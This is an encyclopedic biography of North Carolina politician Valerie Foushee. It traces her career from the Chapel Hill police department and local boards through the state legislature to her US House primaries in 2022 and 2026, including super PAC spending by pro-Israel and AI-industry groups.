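# Valerie Foushee: her career from Chapel Hill local office to the US House

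## The police department, the school board and the county commission, 1956 to 2012

Valerie Foushee (born May 7, 1956) is an American politician from Orange County, North Carolina. A Democrat, she has represented the state's 4th Congressional District, a safely Democratic seat around Durham and Chapel Hill, since January 2023. She sits on the House committees for science and for transportation, and since 2025 she has co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, according to her campaign biography, Valerie Foushee for Congress' *Valerie's story*. She entered Congress at 66, after 25 years in local and state office. The speaker biography in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Rep. Valerie P. Foushee* gives these dates:

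- 1997 to 2004: Chapel Hill-Carrboro City Board of Education (chair 2001 to 2003)
- 2004 to 2012: Orange County Board of Commissioners (chair 2008 to 2010)
- 2013: North Carolina House of Representatives
- 2013 to 2022: North Carolina Senate
- since January 3, 2023: US House of Representatives

### Education and the police department

Foushee grew up in Pine Knolls, a Black neighborhood of Chapel Hill, and attended segregated schools until sixth grade. She graduated from Chapel Hill High School in 1974, entered the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and left after two years without a degree. In From the Rock Wall's *Valerie P. Foushee*, an oral history recorded in March 2012, she said she had driven a school bus as a student. She then spent almost five years at the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield and kept the books at a private firm, Research & Evaluation Associates, until it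 laid her off. The Chapel Hill Police Department hired her soon after, in 1987, and she stayed for 21 years.

Accounts of Foushee's job at the police department vary. Dixon (2023), in *Valerie Foushee (1956- )*, an entry in the online encyclopedia BlackPast, describes her as a "Chapel Hill Police Officer". The Catt Center's *Valerie P. Foushee*, a profile in an Iowa State University archive, calls her an "administrator", and Axios' *Local Limelight* describes her as starting "in admin". Her own account explains most of the differences. She began as a records clerk on a little over $12,000 a year, moved after about a year and a half to shift work as a desk officer, and was an administrator by the time she left. She describes the desk officer's job as sitting by the police radio through the night, and that title is probably the source of "police officer". Nothing in her account suggests that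 she was ever a sworn officer on patrol. She is also sometimes called a "secretary", which is too narrow a description of her whole 21 years there.

Foushee completed her degree just after she left the police, although some accounts put the degree first. "When I left I was an administrator, without a college degree," she said in the oral history. She had gone back to the university at 50 to study political science and African and Afro-American studies. Chatham Magazine's *The Women's Issue* (2021) dates her graduation to two months after she retired from the police in 2008. She would have been 51 or 52 then, not 53 as some accounts say, because she did not turn 53 until May 2009.

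From 1997 to 2008, Foushee held elected office while working for the police. When she first considered running, she and her husband had to work out a schedule that would free her evenings for meetings.

### The school board and the achievement gap

Foushee became involved in politics through her sons' elementary school. When her elder son started there, the school put him in a program for "at-risk" students without consulting her, according to the North Carolina Department of Administration's *Valerie Foushee*. She objected because she believed that Black children who enter such programs early tend to stay in similar ones throughout school, which limits their achievement. She was working nights by then, and two or three mornings a week she finished her shift at seven and went straight to the school to watch children on the playground and help in the classroom.

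Foushee connected the description of suspects she kept hearing on the police radio, "two black males," with how little she saw teachers expect of Black boys at school, as she recalled in From the Rock Wall's *Valerie P. Foushee*. Teachers encouraged her to join the school's governance committee, an elected body of parents and staff, and some people there suggested she run for the school board. She remembered answering, "Maybe I should not," but she ran in 1997 and won.

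In November 2001 Foushee won a second term, one of three winners among five candidates. She had spent the previous year as vice chair under Nick Didow, who was re-elected with her. *Incumbents, New Member Join Board* (2001), a report in the university's student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, quoted Didow as saying that the board had set aside enough money to carry out every recommendation of its minority student achievement plan. On election day voters also approved a $75 million bond package, including $47 million for schools, which Didow said would let the district build its ninth and tenth elementary schools. Foushee became chair shortly afterwards.

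Within months about 40 residents came to a board meeting to protest the achievement gap, the difference in average test results between white and minority pupils. The Daily Tar Heel, citing an October 2000 figure from the Raleigh *News & Observer*, reported that minority pupils in grades three through eight had scored an average of 31 points lower than white pupils on the state's year-end reading and math tests. One resident asked why people should pay the education tax or vote for bonds if their children were failing. Michelle Cotton, president of the Chapel Hill chapter of the NAACP, said the gap had widened in the 12 years since an earlier campaign to close it. "It's been more talk than action," she said. The chapter wanted a committee to reach out to minority parents, the return of truancy officers, and more effort from the board. Edwin Caldwell, a former board member, said the fault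 lay in classrooms, not with the board.

The criticism did apply to Foushee, who had been chair for only a few months but had sat on the board for more than four years. That August the school system took "equity and excellence" as its theme for the year. A spokeswoman told Davis (2002), in *Schools Tackle Security, Educational Gap Issues*, that the board was trying to remove barriers for minority students, such as those on field trips. The district still relied mainly on the achievement plan it had started about ten years earlier.

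In 2012 Foushee said that "the gap started to close" during her time on the board, and the evidence from those years supports that fairly modest claim. The Daily Tar Heel (2002) reported in September that Black students' proficiency ratings had risen 5 percent for the second year running. *Officials Discuss Achievement Gap*, also in The Daily Tar Heel, described a public summit on the plan in the fall. Superintendent Neil Pedersen said there that the achievement gap had shrunk at elementary, middle and high school level, and faster than the state average, but he conceded a lack of success in raising high school test scores. Nettie Collins-Hart, an assistant superintendent who had worked on the plan from the start, said, "We've got to do it quicker, and we've got to do it better."

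It is harder to say how much credit the board deserves, because the gap was narrowing across North Carolina. Statewide, 88.8 percent of white pupils in grades three through eight passed both reading and math in 2002–2003, against 66.9 percent of Black pupils, and North Carolina Insight's *Educational Achievement Bridging the Gap* (2017) describes that 21.9-point difference as smaller than before. Pedersen's comparison with the state average is the best reason to think that the district did more than follow the statewide trend, but it came from the official in charge of the plan.

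The later figures look much worse. In January 2008 the Carrboro Citizen, a local weekly, reported that about 44 percent of the district's Black elementary pupils had passed both tests, against 93 percent of white pupils, a gap of 49 points. This is not directly comparable with the 31-point gap from 2000, because the state had since changed its test standards and the 2000 figure covered all minority pupils and more grades. Scores had been rising until the new standards arrived, according to a summary of the Independent Weekly's *Racial Gap Persists in CHCCS Schools* (2010). Still, the local NAACP saw no lasting success. In 2010, when the local political blog OrangePolitics wrote that the gap had "closed very little" in 17 years, the chapter argued that the board's current policies would widen it. Foushee had left the board by then, and she allowed for the reversal in her own account, saying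 that what happened afterwards "is what happens across the country".

### A seat on the county commission

The Orange County Board of Commissioners, or county commission, sets the county's budget, property tax and services. It also decides how much local money the schools get, since North Carolina's school boards cannot levy taxes. The main reason Foushee gave for moving from the school board to the commission was that she thought the commissioners did not understand what the schools needed. She later admitted that their talk of "competing needs" had been "just buzz, until I became a Commissioner".

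The other issue in the 2004 race was a proposal to merge the county's two school districts. Foushee said she could support a merger only if it would raise student achievement, and she did not believe this one would do that or save money. Five Democrats ran for two seats in the July primary. With 39 of 44 precincts counted, OrangePolitics' *Late Breaking Coverage* (2004) showed her leading with 6,204 votes, ahead of the incumbents Moses Carey (5,896) and Margaret Brown (5,641), who lost her seat. Commenters on the blog did not see the result as a verdict on the merger, because one winner supported it and the other opposed it. When Foushee took the oath in December, she declined to take positions. "My first obligation is to learn so that I can be effective," she told Strong (2004), in *Mix of old, new greets commissioners*.

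She won a second term in 2008 without an opponent. The board grew from five members to seven that year, after a 2006 referendum that also divided the county into districts, and Foushee expected the newcomers to bring "new energy" (Dickson, 2008, *Pelissier wins at-large seat*). Her priorities for the term were affordable housing, homelessness, and economic development that would reduce the county's reliance on the property tax.

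In December 2008, after a year as vice chair, she was chosen as chair by her colleagues. According to Orange County, state law requires every county board to pick its leadership each December, so a chair serves a year at a time. OrangePolitics' *New leadership for County Commissioners* compared the duties to those of a mayor but noted that the post rotated and that every commissioner in recent memory had held it for at least a year. The chair had standing and ran the meetings, but the post did not bring a majority on the board.

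Several biographies, including those from Chatham Magazine and her campaign, call her the first Black woman elected to the commission. Whether she was also the first to chair it is less well documented. The OrangePolitics post raised the question of whether her selection was a historical first but did not settle it. It very probably was, since the chair must be a sitting member and she took the post only four years after her election.

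### The waste transfer station

A dispute over the Eubanks Road landfill continued through most of her time on the commission. Chapel Hill opened the landfill in 1972, and the county took ownership in 2000. The landfill is next to the Rogers Road neighborhood, also called Rogers-Eubanks, where Black families had lived for nearly 150 years and most residents had low incomes. Most homes drew their water from wells. The Daily Tar Heel (2009) reported that a survey by the university's school of public health found E. coli and signs of fecal contamination in the drinking water, though earlier county-funded tests had found nothing.

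Neloa Jones, who spoke for the neighborhood at a meeting of local governments in September 2007, said that Howard Lee, the mayor in 1972, had told residents the landfill would close after ten years and that they would get a park and other amenities. *County delays waste transfer station plan* (Sisk, 2007) reports that the speech received an ovation. Carrboro's mayor, Mark Chilton, doubted that anyone had made a "genuine commitment" to keep further waste facilities off Eubanks Road, but his letter, posted in OrangePolitics' *Commissioners discuss waste transfer station tonight* (2007), accepted that the plan raised questions of fairness.

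By 2007 the landfill was filling up. The county planned a transfer station, where collection trucks would unload trash for larger trucks to haul to a landfill elsewhere. In March the commissioners, including Foushee, voted unanimously to put it at the Eubanks Road landfill. "I am not proud of where we are at this point," she said at the meeting, adding that the board had run out of time. Speaking for the neighbors, the Rev. Robert Campbell responded that they had "had enough" (Dickson 2007, *Commissioners approve transfer station for solid waste at Eubanks Road site*).

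Residents formed a coalition against what they called environmental racism. The county needed Chapel Hill to rezone the land, so residents also asked the town council to refuse. In September the county manager postponed the rezoning application. In November Carey, then chair, announced a change of position, and Foushee backed a new search, saying the public was "owed a response" (Sisk and Dickson, 2007, *Commissioners reopen waste site search*).

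The new search, which used formal criteria and a consultant, Olver Inc., led away from Rogers Road to farmland off N.C. 54 in the west of the county, where people were also furious. *A Sad Day For Orange County* (2008), a hostile OrangePolitics post about the December 2008 vote for that site, complained that it was beside a reservoir, far from the interstates and from the towns that produced the trash, and that the owner wanted $3 million for land worth less than $750,000. The post names five commissioners in favor and one, Pam Hemminger, who objected. It refers to those "attending" and omits only Foushee among the seven members, so she was evidently absent.

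In May 2009 Chapel Hill's mayor, Kevin Foy, suggested a town-owned site on Millhouse Road, about half a mile from the landfill, that the consultant had already scored low. That June the board voted 4 to 3 to keep it under consideration. Foushee, now chair, dissented with Alice Gordon and Mike Nelson. She objected because officials had promised Rogers-Eubanks residents, at a meeting she attended, that the site would be dropped if they opposed it, and they did. "I'm still not interested in entertaining it," she said (Sisk, 2009, *County votes 4-3 to consider Millhouse site*).

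In September the board split along the same lines again, this time over a plan to choose, within 60 to 90 days, one of the sites or a deal with neighboring Durham County. By then the list included a second Millhouse Road parcel, this one owned by the county. Nelson said the board had "lost credibility" (Ross and Sisk, 2009, *County sets timetable for transfer site pick*). The town council then voted 5 to 2 against a study of its own site (Ross, 2009, *Council rejects waste-site plan for Millhouse Road*), but the county's parcel remained under consideration.

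The board ended the search on December 7, 2009. It voted 6 to 1 to truck the county's trash to Durham's transfer station for three to five years and to rule out Millhouse Road for any future station. Steve Yuhasz cast the only no vote because he wanted to keep every option open. The search had cost $490,584 at last count, according to Sisk (2009), in *County opts to truck trash to Durham*. Campbell, who had opposed the plan from the beginning, called the decision reasonable. Nelson and Bernadette Pelissier still worried that Orange County was sending its waste to another, probably poorer, community. At the same meeting, the board unanimously gave Foushee a second year as chair.

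Her record in the case is more mixed than the 2009 dissents suggest. She helped to put the station at Eubanks Road, then supported reopening the question, and from then on stood by what officials had told the residents. Her vote never decided the outcome. She was on the losing side of both close votes while she chaired the board. The motion that eventually resolved the matter came from Barry Jacobs, on the advice of a new county manager, and included Nelson's amendment about Millhouse Road. The newspaper reports do not cover any private efforts she may have made to persuade colleagues.

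She took the same position in a dispute over landfill fees in May 2011. The commissioners planned to raise the landfill's dumping fee by $5 a ton to pay for improvements around Rogers Road. Chapel Hill and Carrboro, which sent 46 percent of the waste, objected that the increase came just before they had to pass their budgets. Carrboro estimated that it would cost the town about $20,000 that year. The towns asked to start with a $2 increase, which Jacobs preferred. Foushee, whom Lucas (2011) described as "visibly frustrated", argued that the board was again threatening to back away from its commitments to the neighborhood. The board went ahead with the $5 increase. The following year she won a seat in the state House and left the commission.

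## The North Carolina House and Senate, 2013 to 2022

In 2012 Foushee ran for House District 50, an open seat covering parts of Orange and Durham counties. She won the May Democratic primary against Travis Phelps with 80.5 percent of the vote, 11,351 to 2,744, according to Ballotpedia's *Valerie Foushee*. *Foushee, Chaney to face off in November* (Dickson, 2012) put her share at nearly 85 percent, but from an evidently incomplete count of about 9,300 votes. In the general election she beat the Republican, Rod Chaney, by 24,806 votes to 20,266, or 55.0 percent to 45.0. None of her later state elections was as close.

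Foushee joined a heavily outnumbered Democratic minority. Ballotpedia's *2012 elections review* (2012) shows that Republicans won 77 of the 120 House seats, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2013) lists 33 Republicans and 17 Democrats in the Senate. The new governor, Pat McCrory, was also a Republican.

These numbers mattered because overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the members voting in each chamber, or 72 votes in a full House and 30 in a full Senate. Republicans had more than that in both chambers until the end of 2018, so after the Democrat Roy Cooper became governor in January 2017, they could override his vetoes without Democratic votes. The 2018 election ended those supermajorities, leaving the Senate with 29 Republicans and 21 Democrats, according to The Daily Tar Heel (2020). Republicans did not regain them before Foushee left.

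In January 2020, the Senate tried to override Cooper's veto of Senate Bill 553 from the previous September, but the 28 to 21 vote fell two short. OnTheIssues' *Valerie Foushee in NC legislative records* lists Foushee among the noes. The Democrats had to stay together to block the bill, because the override would have passed the Senate if two of them had switched. If only Foushee had switched, it would still have failed by one vote.

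### Eight months in the House

House Bill 589, the 2013 election law, required voters to show photo identification. The House gave it final approval by 73 votes to 41 on July 25, and it became law on August 12, according to LegiScan's *NC H589* (2013). INDY Week reported that Foushee voted against it with her party. That evening she had also voted to debate the bill in a committee of the whole, in which the entire chamber sits as one committee under looser rules. The motion failed, and all 41 votes for it came from Democrats, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #1335* (2013).

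Her best-known bill that year was the Equal Pay Act, which she led with three other Democrats, Deborah Ross, Deb McManus and Paul Tine. It covered state and local government and any private employer with more than five employees, according to the summary in the UNC School of Government's *Equal Pay Act* (2013), though INDY Week described it as a measure for state workers. The bill barred employers from paying one sex less than the other for the same quantity and quality of the same class of work, but allowed higher pay for seniority, skill or different duties. Workers could complain to the state's Department of Labor or sue for the missing wages, and employers could not comply by cutting another worker's pay.

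The conservative Civitas Institute named HB 603 its "Bad Bill of the Week". In *HB 603 discourages hiring women*, the institute accepted the principle of equal pay but called the bill red tape for small businesses and complained about its many exceptions. The House never debated these objections. The sponsors filed the bill on April 8, and it went to the House Rules Committee the next day. The North Carolina General Assembly (2013) records no vote on it.

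Most of her other bills also failed, as did most Democrats' bills, though a campaign biography reproduced in The Five Fifths' *Valerie Foushee* credits her with passing several local ones. In September she told INDY Week she had learned that two people with different ideologies could discuss a specific situation and agree, and that "when you stop yelling so loud, it's easier for people to hear you."

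### The appointment to the Senate

Foushee moved from the House to the Senate after Ellie Kinnaird resigned in August 2013. Kinnaird, an 81-year-old Democrat, was in her ninth term as senator for Orange and Chatham counties. She was frustrated with the Republican majority and with how little Democrats could do in the legislature, and she wanted to help people get the identification they would now need to vote, according to WRAL's *Kinnaird seat draws a crowd* and INDY Week.

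When a North Carolina state senator leaves mid-term, the senator's party chooses the replacement. In District 23, a committee of four Democratic officials, two from each county, was to choose. State law then required Governor McCrory to appoint the committee's nominee, the local news site Chapelboro explained, so he had no say in the result. The new senator would serve the rest of Kinnaird's term, through December 2014.

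Foushee was the first to declare publicly. She said she wanted to represent all of Orange County again, as she had on the county commission, and had the backing of two sitting commissioners and seven members of the Chapel Hill-Carrboro school board, according to Chapelboro. The move also offered her a safer seat. WRAL called District 23 one of the few "safe" Democratic seats on the map Republicans had drawn in 2011, whereas she had just won District 50 with 55 percent of the vote.

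Six other people put their names forward:

- Alice Bordsen, a former state representative who had served five terms
- Heidi Chapman, a Chapel Hill attorney
- Mark Chilton, the mayor of Carrboro
- Lynette Hartsell, an attorney from Cedar Grove
- Jim Porto, a former mayor of Carrboro
- Amy Tiemann, an author with a doctorate in neuroscience who had helped to found the advocacy group MomsRising

The committee met in public at the Chatham Community Library in Pittsboro on Sunday, September 8. Its members split between Foushee and Tiemann in the first round. Chapelboro reported that they then conferred briefly and voted unanimously for Foushee, who said she was surprised. Chilton told INDY Week that "Valerie would have been my next choice." Foushee moved to the Senate on September 13. Her House seat went to Graig Meyer, whom the party had originally named to the committee that would fill it. He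 followed her into the Senate nine years later.

### Four elections without a primary opponent

Don Knowles, one of the Chatham members of the committee, reminded the audience in Pittsboro that the voters would have the last word, beginning with the Democratic primary in May 2014. INDY Week's sources expected Foushee to face challengers in it. None appeared, then or in any later year, and in November she won by a wide margin every time:

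| Year | Republican opponent | Foushee's votes | Foushee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Mary Lopez-Carter | 53,652 | 68.2% |
| 2016 | Mary Lopez-Carter | 79,520 | 68.1% |
| 2018 | Tom Glendinning | 73,332 | 71.3% |
| 2020 | Tom Glendinning | 88,429 | 68.3% |

A Democrat in a district this safe was likely to lose only in a primary, and the four committee members were the only people who ever had to choose between Foushee and another Democrat for the seat. Her support was uneven across the district. In 2020 she won 75.4 percent of the vote in Orange County but only 55.9 percent in Chatham, according to GameTimePA's *2020 North Carolina State Senate* (2020).

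### The bills she led

Foushee co-sponsored several of the measures associated with her but did not lead them. In the legislature's records, primary sponsors lead a bill and co-sponsors add their names in support. Campaign websites tend to use "sponsored" for both.

In her last two-year session, 2021–22, Foushee sat on the Senate committees for education, the budget, finance, commerce and insurance, and state and local government. The North Carolina General Assembly lists her as a primary sponsor of 36 bills from that session, eight of them with her name first. Three became law. The other 33 never got out of Senate committees, with 27 ending in the Rules Committee and six in the budget committee. They included bills to raise the minimum wage, ratify the Equal Rights Amendment, legalize marijuana and study the effects of automation on the workforce. She also remained interested in waste, sponsoring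 one bill to help counties manage it and another to protect children from leaking garbage trucks.

Two of the three laws were local. One changed Chapel Hill's charter to deal with the town's investments, and the other let Goldston, a small town in Chatham County, annex land that did not touch its boundary. Local bills are often the easiest for a minority member to pass, because they concern one town or county and rarely divide the parties.

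Foushee led the third law, which applied statewide, with two Republicans, Vickie Sawyer and Danny Britt, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate bills passed by the Senate*. It limits the age difference to four years when someone under 18 marries. The original bill would have set the minimum age for marriage at 18, but legislators lowered that to 16 before passing it. Natasha Marcus, a Democratic senator who voted for the final version, blamed lobbyists and "conservative support for child marriages" for the change (Marcus (2021), in *Latest Updates from the NCGA*). Though weaker than its sponsors had proposed, the law is probably the best example of the kind of agreement Foushee had talked about in 2013.

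She worked longest against the shackling of pregnant prisoners. In 2015 she and two other Democrats, Erica Smith-Ingram (later Erica Smith) and Terry Van Duyn, introduced a bill on the treatment of pregnant women in prisons and jails (North Carolina General Assembly, *Healthy Pregnancies/Prisoners and Detainees*, 2015). The three tried again in 2017 and 2018. In the spring of 2018 the prison system changed its policy after advocates complained about two incidents, and Knopf (2018) reported that the new rules ended shackling during labor. The Democrats wanted this in law so that officials could not simply reverse it. Their 2018 bill also covered pregnancy and the period after birth, and would have set aside $250,000 to carry out the rules and train staff. It stalled in the Senate Rules Committee (UNC School of Government, *Healthy Mother & Child/Shackling Prohibition*, 2018), as did a 2019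 version that Smith and Foushee led (UNC School of Government, *Healthy Mother Healthy Child*, 2019).

The law came in September 2021, through a House bill with three Republicans and one Democrat as its main sponsors. According to Thompson (2021), it limits the use of restraints on pregnant women in jails and prisons from the second trimester until after the birth. The bill was not Foushee's, but the North Carolina Department of Administration rightly lists the issue among those she worked on, and six years of Democratic bills may have helped keep it on the legislature's agenda.

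Foushee did less on equal pay in the Senate than she had in the House. Three other Democrats led a 2017 bill against pay discrimination, which she co-sponsored, and the North Carolina General Assembly (2017) records no vote on that bill either. Open States includes a 2022 bill to write the protections of *Roe v. Wade* into state law among those she sponsored, but the legislature's list of bills she led does not include it, so she was also a co-sponsor there.

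Foushee had focused on school funding since her time on the school board, and her 2018 campaign said she had advocated bipartisan school funding reform. In 2021 she helped lead a bill to restore lottery money for schools, but it stalled in the budget committee. Two of her broader bills also failed to become law. In 2017 she and two colleagues proposed extending unpaid family leave to people caring for grandparents, grandchildren and in-laws (Reed, 2017). A 2019 package she introduced with Jeff Jackson and Kirk deViere would have established automatic voter registration, public funding for campaigns and nonpartisan elections for appeals judges, according to the NC Council of Churches (2019).

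### House Bill 2 and its repeal

On March 23, 2016, the North Carolina Senate voted 32 to 0 to pass HB2, which reversed a Charlotte ordinance that let transgender people use the public bathroom of their choice. Democrats walked out moments before the vote, complaining that Republicans had left them out of the drafting, according to Carolina Journal's *Senate Democrats walk out of vote overturning bathroom ordinance*. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #3* (2016) lists Foushee as one of 11 Democrats not voting.

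Nine months later, at a special session in December, she voted against repealing HB2. The Senate's Republican leader, Phil Berger, had offered a repeal but linked it to a temporary ban on city rules protecting transgender people's use of bathrooms. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Carolina Senate rejects repeal of transgender bathroom law* describes the two as separate provisions, and the Senate voted only on the repeal. It failed 16 to 32, with all 16 Democrats who voted, including Foushee, against it, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #6* (2016). Their votes would have been enough to pass it, and the linked ban is the most likely reason they voted no.

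The compromise that replaced HB2 on March 30, 2017 divided both parties. WFAE's *Governor Cooper Signs HB2 Repeal Into Law* (2017) reports that it passed the Senate 32 to 16 and the House 70 to 48, and that Cooper, who supported it, signed it the same day. LGBT advocates objected that it still stopped local governments from passing their own anti-discrimination ordinances until 2020, according to WHQR's *NC Legislature Repeals HB2 with Compromise Bill Leaving Both Sides with Complaints* (2017). Nine Democratic senators voted for the deal. Foushee and five other Democrats voted against it, as did ten Republicans, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #50* (2017). One of those Republicans was Dan Bishop, the sponsor of HB2, who presumably thought the compromise gave away too much. Foushee probably voted no because she shared the advocates'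 objection.

### Medicaid expansion

When Foushee moved to the Senate, she named Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, as a priority. The federal Affordable Care Act offered states money to cover more people, but North Carolina rejected the expansion in a 2013 law (AAUW NC, 2019). Democrats repeatedly filed bills to reverse this. Foushee co-sponsored one in 2017, and three other senators led the main Senate bill of 2019. In May 2020 she became a primary sponsor, with Gladys Robinson and Dan Blue, of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Close the Medicaid Coverage Gap/Funds*, which would have repealed the 2013 ban. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee the day after they filed it and never came to a vote (Open States, *SB 834*, 2020).

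Two years later, Senate Republicans also backed Medicaid expansion. On June 2, 2022, the Senate passed House Bill 149 by 44 to 1, and Foushee voted yes with every other Democrat present, as the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #565* (2022) shows. The House still had to accept the Senate's version, and Open States' *HB 149* lists the bill's last action as a referral to the House Rules Committee that same day. North Carolina did not adopt expansion until March 2023, when Foushee was already in Congress.

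## Elections to the US House, 2022 to 2026

David Price, a Democrat who had represented the 4th District for all but two years since 1987, decided not to run again in 2022. That opened a seat he had sought in every election from 1986 through 2020, according to the Associated Press. A court-approved map that February added Alamance and Person counties to the district and cut parts of Chatham and Wake. Durham and Orange counties remained its core, and the Democratic primary was still the decisive election.

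Eight Democrats ran in the primary on May 17. Foushee won with 40,531 votes (46.15 percent). Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, came second with 32,424 (36.92 percent), and the singer Clay Aiken was third with 7.4 percent. Foushee did not need a majority because North Carolina allows a runoff only when no candidate gets more than 30 percent. In November she beat the Republican, Courtney Geels, with 66.9 percent of the vote, and became the first woman and the first Black person to represent the district.

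### Super PACs in the 2022 primary

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. A candidate's campaign can take only a few thousand dollars from each donor, so one super PAC can easily outspend the candidate it supports.

Two outside groups spent over $3 million for Foushee near the end of the campaign, according to David Dayen, executive editor of the progressive magazine The American Prospect. United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, spent $2.1 million. Protect Our Future, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent a little over $1 million. In total, outside groups spent more than $3.8 million, a state record for a primary at the time, according to WYSU's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026).

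Other reports give different figures for AIPAC's spending. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) puts it at almost $2.5 million, while NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* mentions only $433,000 that went directly to Foushee's campaign, more than half of what the campaign raised. Since a PAC may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, most of the $433,000 must have come from individual donors through AIPAC. The Intercept's figure may include this money as well as AIPAC's own spending.

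AIPAC had a clear reason to take an interest in the race, since Allam had criticized the Israeli government and the blockade of Gaza. Protect Our Future presented itself as a group for candidates who would work to prevent pandemics, which does not obviously explain why it preferred Foushee to Allam. Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud, was also lobbying Congress on cryptocurrency rules that year.

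The spending angered many local activists, and the Progressive Caucus of the North Carolina Democratic Party removed Foushee over AIPAC's support. Allam's campaign later calculated that Foushee and her allies had spent $94.94 for each vote she received, compared with $28.59 on Allam's side. Multiplying those figures by each candidate's votes gives totals of about $3.8 million and $0.9 million. Foushee has said that donations do not influence her votes. She has also criticized *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way for super PACs.

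The Congressional Progressive Caucus PAC's endorsement of Foushee is dated June 13, 2022, almost four weeks after she won the primary, so it cannot have helped her against Allam. Some accounts still list the PAC among her supporters in that primary.

Foushee had no primary opponent in 2024. In November she won 308,064 of 428,780 votes, or 71.8 percent, against the Republican Eric Blankenburg and a Libertarian.

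### The rematch with Allam

Allam filed for her second run on December 11, 2025, ten days after Foushee, according to candidate records from Orange County. Mary Patterson, a substitute teacher in Durham, also ran but raised no money. A 2023 map had changed the district again, replacing Alamance and Person counties with northern Chatham and part of western Wake. Dayen noted that the new map had removed some pockets of support for Foushee.

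Allam was 32 and Foushee 69, and national coverage treated the race as a test of whether Democrats wanted younger leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders and the group Justice Democrats endorsed Allam. Governor Josh Stein, former governor Roy Cooper and the Congressional Progressive Caucus endorsed Foushee, this time before the primary.

The two candidates agreed on a good deal. Both wanted to block arms sales to Israel and overturn *Citizens United*, and local papers expected them to vote much alike in Congress. Foushee also campaigned on Medicare for All and a Green New Deal. When asked about Allam running to her left, she answered, "I was a progressive before she was born." Their differences were narrower:

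- Allam wanted to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Foushee called for defunding and "dismantling" it but would not say "abolish".
- Allam called Israel's conduct in Gaza a genocide and pressed Foushee to use the word.
- Allam refused money from corporate PACs. Foushee had taken it from companies including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Meta and Google, and said that such donors had interests in the district.
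- Allam supported a national moratorium on new data centers, which Foushee did not.

Allam also argued that Foushee did not oppose President Trump visibly enough. According to Chapelboro, Foushee cited her voting record and her experience passing bills while in the minority in her defense.

Foushee's position on Israel had changed considerably since 2022. She visited the country in March 2024 on a trip that AIPAC organized, and met Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. At a town hall in Carrboro in August 2025, someone asked whether she regretted benefiting from AIPAC's money. "You all know that I took the money from AIPAC," she said, and told the audience to check what she had taken since and how she had voted. Her campaign then announced that she had received nothing from AIPAC since February 2024 and would not accept its support in 2026. She also co-sponsored the Block the Bombs Act, which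 would restrict sales of some offensive weapons to Israel. Dayen credited the change largely to grassroots organizing in the district. AIPAC's super PAC appears to have stayed out of the race. Its spokesman told Politico that it was "not involved in or participating in any way".

### Outside money in 2026

In mid-February, outside groups were spending more than ten times as much for Allam as for Foushee. The largest was American Priorities, a new PAC set up to oppose AIPAC's influence in Democratic primaries. Foushee's only outside support was $100,000 from the Rolling Sea Action Fund, the super PAC of the Congressional Black Caucus.

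Foushee's campaign responded on its website with a "red box", a public notice that candidates use to tell super PACs which messages would help. Campaigns avoid the ban on coordination by publishing this advice where anyone can read it. Foushee's campaign wrote that voters needed to see "IMMEDIATELY" that the ads for Allam were false, and complained of "more than a million dollars in dark money spending" on Allam's behalf. Dayen commented that Foushee was asking for dark money to counter dark money, which seems fair.

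About ten days before the primary, two groups started spending heavily to support Foushee. The table gives the latest figure reported for each group. The figures for the smaller groups supporting Allam date from mid-February and are probably too low.

| Group | Candidate supported | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Foushee | about $1.6 million |
| Article One PAC | Foushee | $600,000 |
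| Rolling Sea Action Fund | Foushee | $150,000 |
| American Priorities | Allam | nearly $1 million |
| Leaders We Deserve | Allam | $276,000 |
| Justice Democrats | Allam | $228,000 |
| Three smaller groups | Allam | $89,000 |

This comes to roughly $2.35 million for Foushee and $1.6 million for Allam. WYSU reported that federal filings showed a total of more than $4.4 million, which broke the 2022 record. By comparison, Foushee's own campaign had raised just over $550,000 by February 11.

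Published spending totals for the same group differ mainly because they were compiled on different dates. In the last weeks before an election, super PACs must report new spending within 24 hours, so the total rises with each filing. In late February, Dayen found about $270,000 from Jobs and Democracy PAC in the filings and heard from sources that another $420,000 was coming. Just after the primary, The Intercept reported a total of $1.3 million, and NOTUS reported about $1.6 million. The PAC's filings in April supported the higher figure, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, so The Intercept was probably using an older count.

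### The Anthropic-funded PAC

Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats and belongs to a network run by Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former members of Congress founded, one from each party. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and is the only donor it has disclosed. Public First Action says it has raised more than $50 million and does not have to name its other donors, so the money spent on Foushee may not all have come from Anthropic.

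The network wants safety standards and transparency rules for AI companies and wants states to remain free to set their own rules, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation, according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). It was referring to groups such as Leading the Future, a larger super PAC that opposes stricter rules and is funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

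These reasons apply to the network as a whole, but the PAC most likely chose Foushee because she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. It also bought $300,000 of ads for Josh Gottheimer, another of the three co-chairs. Dayen saw at least a suggestion of a conflict of interest, because an AI company was helping to pay for ads for two of the three people leading the party's work on AI policy.

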